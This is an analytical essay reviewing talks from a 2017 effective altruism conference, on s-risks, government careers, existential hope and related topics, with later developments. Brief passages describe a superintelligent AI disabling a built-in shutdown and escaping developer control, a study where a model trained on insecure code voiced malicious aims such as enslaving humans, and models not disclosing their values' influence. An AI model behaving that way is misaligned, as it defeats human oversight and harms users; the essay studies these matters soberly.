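Daniel claimed that s-risks are "not much more unlikely" than extinction caused by superintelligent AI, but gave no probability for either. His main argument was that anyone who takes extinction from AI seriously needs only a few more assumptions to take s-risks seriously too.

Even a few assumptions can make a large difference. Suppose, purely for illustration, that AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction. Three more things must then be true for the accidental route: computers can suffer, the AI has a use for minds that can, and those minds suffer severely in vast numbers. If each has an even chance, given the ones before it, the probability is:

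5% × ½ × ½ × ½ ≈ 0.6%

This is an eighth of the extinction risk, which some people would call "not much more unlikely". But if each has a one in ten chance, the s-risk is a thousand times less likely than extinction. Whether Daniel's claim is right depends on which of these is closer to the truth.

An audience member questioned the third condition, asking why a superintelligence would create minds that suffer when it could create minds that feel nothing. Daniel answered that machine learning systems improve through signals about how well they are doing. He did not think the algorithms of 2017 suffered much, but later systems might learn the same way and be more sentient. Pain has a similar function in people, and those who cannot feel it often injure themselves. This is a reason to expect AI systems to need some signal of failure, but it does not show that the signal has to be painful. Gloor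 had already conceded that it was unclear whether an AI's workers would perform best if they sometimes suffered.

FRI, now the Center on Long-Term Risk, had a reply to multiplying the probabilities. In its 2016 paper, it argued that an AI needs only one reason to create suffering, and that people tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of many unlikely things will happen. If there were ten independent routes with a 1% chance each, the chance of at least one happening would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. But Daniel's routes are not independent. If computers cannot suffer, nearly all the routes fail, and adding more of the same kind barely raises the total chance. During questions, he mentioned one exception, a messier future in which people misuse some new technology for profit, much as they now farm animals.

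The center acknowledges that accidental minds could also be happy, but replies that happiness counts for less if preventing suffering comes first, and that people value only a narrow range of good experiences. Few would care much about a mind that appeared by chance and felt a few seconds of bliss. The first reply will persuade only people who already give priority to suffering. The second has wider appeal, but it is a reason to think s-risks are worse compared with accidental happiness, not that they are more likely.

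In the written version of his talk, Daniel says that if someone worries about extinction from AI but not about s-risks, "the burden of proof is on them". This is too strong. A paperclip maximiser would kill everyone whether or not computers can feel anything, so a person can consistently fear extinction and doubt that artificial sentience is possible. Daniel needed to give that person a reason to change their mind. Later in 2017, his FRI colleagues Sotala and Gloor went further in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, calling s-risks comparable to extinction in both severity and probability.

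Daniel also answered two other doubts. One was that suffering on a cosmic scale sounds absurd when nobody has yet reached Mars. He replied that people judge probability partly by how easily they can recall an example, so they tend to underestimate the chance of things that have never happened. The other was that the argument resembles Pascal's wager, in which hell is so terrible that even a tiny chance of it should decide how you live. Daniel replied that Pascal relied on one arbitrary collection of ancient books, whereas fears about s-risks come from current science and general knowledge of the world. Researchers can use that knowledge to assign probabilities to different futures, and may find that the chance of an s-risk is not negligible.

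The difference is real, because evidence about brains or machine learning could change the estimate. Daniel described how to estimate the probability, but he didn't give an estimate. His reply shows that s-risks are a reasonable subject for research, but not that their probability is high enough to avoid Pascal's problem.

### What could anyone do about it?

Daniel admitted that nobody had found a very good way to reduce s-risks. He thought some existing work on AI safety and policy already helped, for instance by making competition between AI systems less likely. Protection against pandemics or asteroids might save humanity from extinction but would barely change how much suffering the future contained, so for anyone worried about s-risks, AI was more important than the other existential risks.

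He used a different toy example in each version to show how work on s-risks could differ from work on extinction. In the written one, developers make a superintelligent AI shut down by default after 1,000 years. This would come much too late to prevent extinction but would stop suffering from continuing for millions of years. It would also limit the area affected, since nothing can travel more than 1,000 light years in that time and our galaxy is about 100,000 light years across. However, a superintelligent AI with goals beyond the first 1,000 years would have a strong reason to disable the shutdown.

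Daniel described a scenario in which developers lose control of an AI but have at least ensured that it creates no sentient simulations or worker programs. He said this exact safeguard would probably be hard to achieve. The developers would need to define sentience well enough for a machine to recognise it, and the rule would have to keep working after their other controls had failed.

Gloor had suggested a more practical version, a simple backup goal that takes over if the main one fails certain safety checks. Someone would still have to choose the checks and make sure the backup took over at the right time. Gloor thought such measures would be easiest to introduce among developers who already worried about safety, and therefore most useful against near misses. He also wanted safety researchers to solve the problems behind the worst near misses first, so that later progress would not lead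 to one. Daniel's view that current safety work already reduces s-risks needs qualifying, because some of that work could make a near miss more likely.

Daniel's broader proposals were to strengthen international cooperation, research which measures work, and widen the moral circle. Future decision-makers who care about sentient programs are less likely to mistreat them. Witwicki's Boston talk was about widening the moral circle. As far as Daniel knew, FRI was the only effective altruist organisation with s-risks as its main focus, so he expected some easy opportunities to remain.

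Daniel was also hopeful about raising money for such a strange cause, because most people had ridiculed fears about superintelligent AI ten years earlier, and by 2017 Bill Gates had endorsed a book about them. The example is encouraging but selective, since many strange causes stay on the fringe and people rarely cite them.

The last question was what to do if moral philosophers have not reached agreement by the time superintelligent AI arrives. Daniel thought they probably would not agree on much of the detail. The published transcript ends partway through his answer.

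### S-risk research after Boston

Daniel later moved to FHI. In EA Forum posts from that period, he put the chance of transformative AI this century at about 20%, before taking other people's opinions into account. This looks low now that Lifland and colleagues expect AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027. His low estimate does little to weaken the argument of his Boston talk, because a lower chance of powerful AI reduces the risks of extinction and of suffering together. He had also come to think that the indirect long-run effects of most actions are extremely hard to predict and do not cancel out. This view is harder to reconcile with the talk, because it makes it difficult to know whether something as broad as stronger international cooperation would reduce s-risks at all.

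Other researchers have since revised the list of routes. DiGiovanni, in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, separates incidental s-risks, which are side effects of large projects, from agential ones, which powerful beings cause intentionally, and natural ones, which happen without anyone's involvement. Intentional harm therefore has its own category, although Daniel had thought it a small part of the problem. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters involving suffering*, compares astronomical suffering with extinction and with the loss of future happiness, and points out that reducing one risk may increase another. A single ranking of risks is therefore less useful than Daniel's title suggests, since a funder also has to check how each project affects the other risks.

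Most of the work listed on the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page in 2026 belongs to two programmes. One, on conflict, studies "safe Pareto improvements", which are changes to the way AI systems bargain that leave every party better off whatever strategies they started with. For example, two systems might agree in advance to renegotiate if their demands clash, instead of carrying out their threats. It is difficult to get systems to accept such changes, since a system that knows a failed negotiation will do less damage may demand more. The center says that adoption is not guaranteed.

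The other programme studies why AI models take on malicious personalities. In one experiment on the center's list, Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code without telling the user it was insecure. The model then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects and said that AI should enslave humans. A model did not do this when its training examples presented the insecure code as a request for a computer security class. Daniel had thought evil intent unlikely because hardly anyone would build it into an AI on purpose. The experiment suggests that something like it can also appear by accident, though a chatbot that expresses malicious views is still very far from an s-risk.

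Neither programme tries to find out whether AI systems can suffer, and researchers still have no agreed test for it. In 2017 Daniel feared that sentient programs would be unable to speak. Today's models speak fluently, but they learned from human writing, so a model might describe pain without feeling any, or deny pain because its developer trained it to. Models' reports about themselves are also unreliable. In another study that the Center on Long-Term Risk lists, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues found that models' own values influenced their answers and that the models often did not disclose this. Some researchers would avoid the problem by not building AI systems that might suffer. Sander Beckers considers the philosophical assumptions behind fears for conscious AI problematic, but argues that anyone who accepts them has a moral duty to call for a ban on developing such AI.

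## Jason Matheny on government work, Max Tegmark on existential hope, and three shorter cases

Only a government could enforce a ban of that kind. Jason Matheny spent his Boston talk encouraging effective altruists to work in government. Matheny ran IARPA, which pays universities and companies to do research for the US intelligence agencies. He spoke without slides because they are harder to get through government review.

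### Why work for a government?

Matheny (2017) had planned to become an architect. Soon after college he found a stray copy of the World Bank's 1993 *World Development Report*, which compared health programmes by how much healthy life they provided per dollar. Some could save a life for less than about $1,000, and the best did far more good than the worst. He went into global health instead of architecture and worked on malaria, tuberculosis and HIV.

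In 2002 scientists built a polio virus from scratch, and Matheny began to worry that someone would recreate smallpox or design something worse. He switched to working on engineered threats and came into contact with the Future of Humanity Institute. He thought people like Nick Bostrom were better at research than he was, so he joined IARPA to get more money to them.

His main argument was that officials direct far more money than they could ever earn and give away. At the White House Office of Management and Budget, which helps to set the president's budget requests, even fairly junior staff influence decisions worth billions. Matheny put the value of such a job like this:

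10% chance of affecting the decision × $10 billion = $1 billion in expectation

IARPA's programme managers have less money but more freedom. They are typically scientists or engineers in their thirties who stay for up to five years and control tens of millions of dollars. In Statecraft's *How to Predict the Future* (2023), Matheny explained that a manager proposes a programme to senior staff and, if they approve it, picks research teams. The teams compete on the same measures, and the agency stops paying those that fail.

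Matheny's example was John Julias, a biologist who had more than $50 million to spend on a programme called Fun GCAT. It funded research into how to tell whether a DNA sequence is dangerous before a machine synthesises it. IARPA spends about a quarter of such a budget on testing whether the work succeeds.

Only governments can make some other decisions, such as whether to go to war or field a new weapon, so a donor cannot pay someone else to make better ones.

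Matheny said little about AI in the talk. He mentioned AI accidents and autonomous weapons among the risks IARPA studied, and said the agency had led White House groups on the long-term effects of AI and co-led the White House's AI research strategy. That strategy, published in October 2016, included the safety and security of AI systems among its seven priorities, but Matheny did not describe its contents or IARPA's contribution. Three months before the talk, in an interview with Eaves (2017), he had named AI, biotechnology and cybertechnology as the three defence technologies that concerned him most, but in Boston he was recruiting for global health and animal welfare as well.

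Matheny said a useful stint in government could last two years or five. He thought people should keep moving between government, industry, universities and non-profits, because an agency that hires only new graduates doesn't learn how other organizations work. Most people at IARPA were contractors, and think tanks also influenced policy from outside government. He suggested looking up the biographies of people in attractive jobs to see how they got there. Agencies found it especially hard to recruit people who understood both policy and technology.

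### Is the job worth a billion dollars?

The $1 billion is the money an official can expect to influence, not the good the official does. To estimate that good, Matheny also needed to say how much better the decision would be and what would have happened if someone else had taken the job.

Suppose, for illustration, that a successful official makes the $10 billion do 5% more good. The expected gain is 10% × 5% × $10 billion, or $50 million. If the next candidate would have had the same chance of success but made the money do only 4% more good, that candidate's expected gain would have been $40 million. The official's own contribution is the difference, $10 million, which is a hundredth of Matheny's figure. An official with bad judgement could easily do worse than the next candidate, making the contribution negative.

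Still, $10 million is more than most people can give away in a lifetime, so a weaker version of the argument holds. Matheny also had a partial answer about replacements. If an agency cannot fill a post, the alternative to a good candidate may be nobody, and the official can take credit for the whole $50 million. His advice is therefore stronger for jobs that few qualified people want than for famous ones with hundreds of applicants.

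He allowed for waste, saying that money an agency director controls would still do a great deal of good if it were only 10% as effective as funding from outside a bureaucracy. But the question about replacements is separate from how well government money works.

By 2023 Matheny was raising that question himself. He told Statecraft that the standard questions research agencies use to judge a proposal do not include "Would this work get done otherwise?" His example was a better phone camera, which companies will build anyway. While he led IARPA, the agency added questions about whether a project might do harm, such as how soon a rival could weaponize the technology and whether the agency would regret developing it if somebody stole it.

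IARPA's work on forecasting shows another weakness in the sum. The agency ran tournaments to find which methods best predict world events, and averaging many people's forecasts did well. Thousands of intelligence analysts used its crowdsourcing tools over about ten years. In 2023, Matheny knew of no similar activity still running in the US agencies. The practice apparently did not last, even though he had gained senior support, spent the money and got good results.

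### From IARPA to RAND

Matheny followed his own advice about moving between sectors. He left IARPA in 2018 and became the founding director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. According to *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023), he then led White House policy on technology and national security under President Biden, and in July 2022 he became president of RAND, a large non-profit research organisation that does much of its work for the US government. He was still its president in May 2026 (RAND, 2026).

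AI is much more prominent at RAND now than it was in the Boston talk. One division contains a Center for AI, Security, and Technology and a Center for the Geopolitics of Artificial General Intelligence, according to RAND's *Matan Chorev Appointed Vice President and Director* (2026). In *Import AI 473* (September 2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark summarised a long RAND paper on how the United States should approach superintelligence. By his account, the paper recommends spending money now to keep options open, because nobody knows which path AI will take. This includes building technology to verify international agreements, which would make it easier to negotiate the kind of joint restraint that Dafoe had thought infeasible.

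### The argument over influence in Washington

Other effective altruists also moved into policy. Bordelon (2023) reported in Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. It paid them through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit it had helped create. The Senate majority leader's three main allies on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity.

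Open Philanthropy gave CSET $55 million before its launch and another $42 million in 2021. In spring 2023 it gave RAND $15.5 million for work on AI and biosecurity, to be spent at Matheny's discretion. That September he joined the trust that helps oversee Anthropic.

The critics agreed with Matheny that a few well-placed people can have a lot of influence, but thought these people were using it badly. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Bordelon that a focus on extinction would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation and lost privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, thought Congress would deal with AI only once before losing interest, so time spent on distant dangers would be a serious loss. RAND's spokesman replied that analysts can study both kinds of risk at once. This is true of RAND, which has many researchers, but it doesn't address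 the worry about Congress.

Raji also feared that licences for advanced AI would protect the companies that could afford them, including OpenAI and Anthropic, which had financial and personal ties to Open Philanthropy. Mike Levine, the foundation's spokesman, said that rules for the most powerful models would instead burden rich companies and spare small ones. Both effects are possible, because a licence would cost OpenAI money today but would also make it harder for a small company to grow into a rival later. Dustin Moskovitz, the foundation's main funder and an early investor in Anthropic, promised to put any profit from that investment into philanthropy.

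Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, denied that it screened applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk. Bordelon found a 2022 Open Philanthropy document that said the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. It also said the programme valued ideological diversity and did not expect any particular worldview. These statements don't amount to a test of belief, but they probably affected who applied.

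There was also a complaint about secrecy. Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher, had shown about 40 congressional staff from both parties a plan for licensing AI, and had asked email recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said he made the request because the plan was unfinished.

That December, *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (2023) described Politico's further reporting that RAND staff had helped shape President Biden's executive order on AI. Politico also obtained a recording of a meeting in which some of their colleagues objected to RAND's work on AI. The following September, Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate's commerce committee, wrote to Matheny to demand documents. In the letter, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), he cited a report that RAND had supplied "substantial" written drafts, particularly for the section requiring developers to report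 on powerful models. He also described Matheny as a current member of Anthropic's trust, although according to Anthropic's notice, Matheny left in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work.

In 2025, Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force* quoted the Boston talk's line about "low-hanging fruit within government positions". An unnamed former defence official said that Matheny had since carried out a plan to "explicitly infiltrate" government and think tanks. A RAND spokesperson replied that Matheny wanted to encourage talented young people to enter public service. The spokesperson also said he had played "no role" in crafting Biden's order, though RAND researchers had given technical help when policymakers asked for it.

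Matheny said he wanted effective altruists in these jobs, so the official was right about that. But "infiltrate" is a poor word for a recruitment speech, because it suggests secrecy and the organisers put the speech on YouTube. RAND's and Cruz's accounts of the order can both be true, since researchers can write much of a policy at the request of the people in charge of it.

Whether donors controlled what these people said is harder to establish. Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* notes that Matheny's ties to CSET do not prove that the think tank or its donors dictated his opinions. But a donor that can choose people who already agree with it does not need to dictate their opinions. This is a good reason to disclose who pays a congressional fellow, as a former chair of the Office of Congressional Ethics urged, but it does not show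 that the fellows are wrong about AI. The blogger Matthew Adelstein told Fortune (2025) that the fact that some wealthy people consider a risk serious "isn't an argument against it".

Trump revoked Biden's order within days of returning to office in January 2025. Anyone who helped write it had influenced an important decision, but only for about fifteen months, and had given opponents a reason to distrust their later advice. Matheny's calculation didn't account for the short duration or the distrust.

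### Max Tegmark and existential hope

Without a transcript or detailed written account, it is unclear what Max Tegmark argued in Boston, but the last phrase of his title, "existential hope", has a definite source.

Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord introduced the term in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (2015), a short FHI report. They began with a problem in Bostrom's definition of existential risk. If a totalitarian regime took over the world and humanity escaped despite having only a slight chance of doing so, humanity's potential would not have been permanently destroyed, so the takeover would not count as an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition. Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought it should count, because the takeover made the future look so much worse. They therefore defined an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value.

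The opposite under this definition is an "existential eucatastrophe", an event after which the world has much more expected value than before. The origin of life may have been one. Existential hope is the chance of such an event. J. R. R. Tolkien coined "eucatastrophe" for the sudden happy turn in a story.

An odd consequence of the idea is that pessimists have more room for existential hope than optimists do. If people think humanity has a 10% chance of a wonderful future and an event raises it to 90%, the expected value of the future goes up about ninefold. If they already thought the chance was 80%, the same event increases the expected value only slightly.

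Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, published in August 2017, shows what interested him at the time, though he may have said something different in Boston. It describes twelve possible futures with superintelligent AI. In some, people live well alongside machines or under their protection, and in others AI replaces humanity or humanity destroys itself first. Tegmark asks readers which future they would prefer.

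He explained his reasons five years later in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview by Wiblin and Harris (2022). He asks students who come to him for career advice what future excites them. A student who could only list diseases and accidents to avoid would plan badly, and he thought society was making the same mistake. The comparison is helpful up to a point, but a student has to satisfy only herself, while people in a society who picture their ideal futures may find that they want incompatible things. Dafoe had asked for help with this problem.

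In the same interview, Tegmark found it hard to imagine humanity deciding to stop for a while and make AI safe. Less than nine months later, in March 2023, his Future of Life Institute published an open letter that asked AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but they did not. In October 2025 the institute organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely.

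### Sentience, basic income and the value of information

Kelly Witwicki, who co-founded the Sentience Institute in 2017, spoke about extending moral concern to every being that can feel, whether animal or machine. The institute later surveyed Americans, and *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* reported that 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI, while 69% in 2023 supported a ban on creating it. The support for a ban suggests that many people take the possibility of sentient AI seriously.

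Alison Fahey asked whether a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions, could support people who lose their work to technology. The charity GiveDirectly was then starting a large trial in Kenya that compared monthly payments with a single lump sum. Early results, published in 2023, showed no overall fall in how much people worked, though some moved from wages to self-employment. This is encouraging evidence about poverty, but it is limited evidence about automation, because the recipients could use the money to start businesses while customers still needed their labour. A country where machines did most jobs would also have to find a way to pay for the income.

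Amanda Askell, then a philosophy student, argued that when two options look equally good, it often makes sense to choose the one with less evidence behind it, because trying it teaches you more. Suppose a donor can make ten grants. A well-studied charity saves 10 lives per grant, and a new one is equally likely to save 20 per grant or none. Giving all ten grants to the first charity saves 100 lives. If the donor tries the new charity once and then gives the other nine grants to whichever is better, the first grant saves 10 lives on average and the rest average 15 each, for an expected total of 145. The advantage disappears if the donor has only one grant or cannot tell whether it worked, a common problem in efforts to prevent a catastrophe that has never happened. Askell later joined Anthropic, where she leads work on the character of its model Claude. She was the main author of the constitution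 that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, and the company expects parts of it to look misguided in retrospect.
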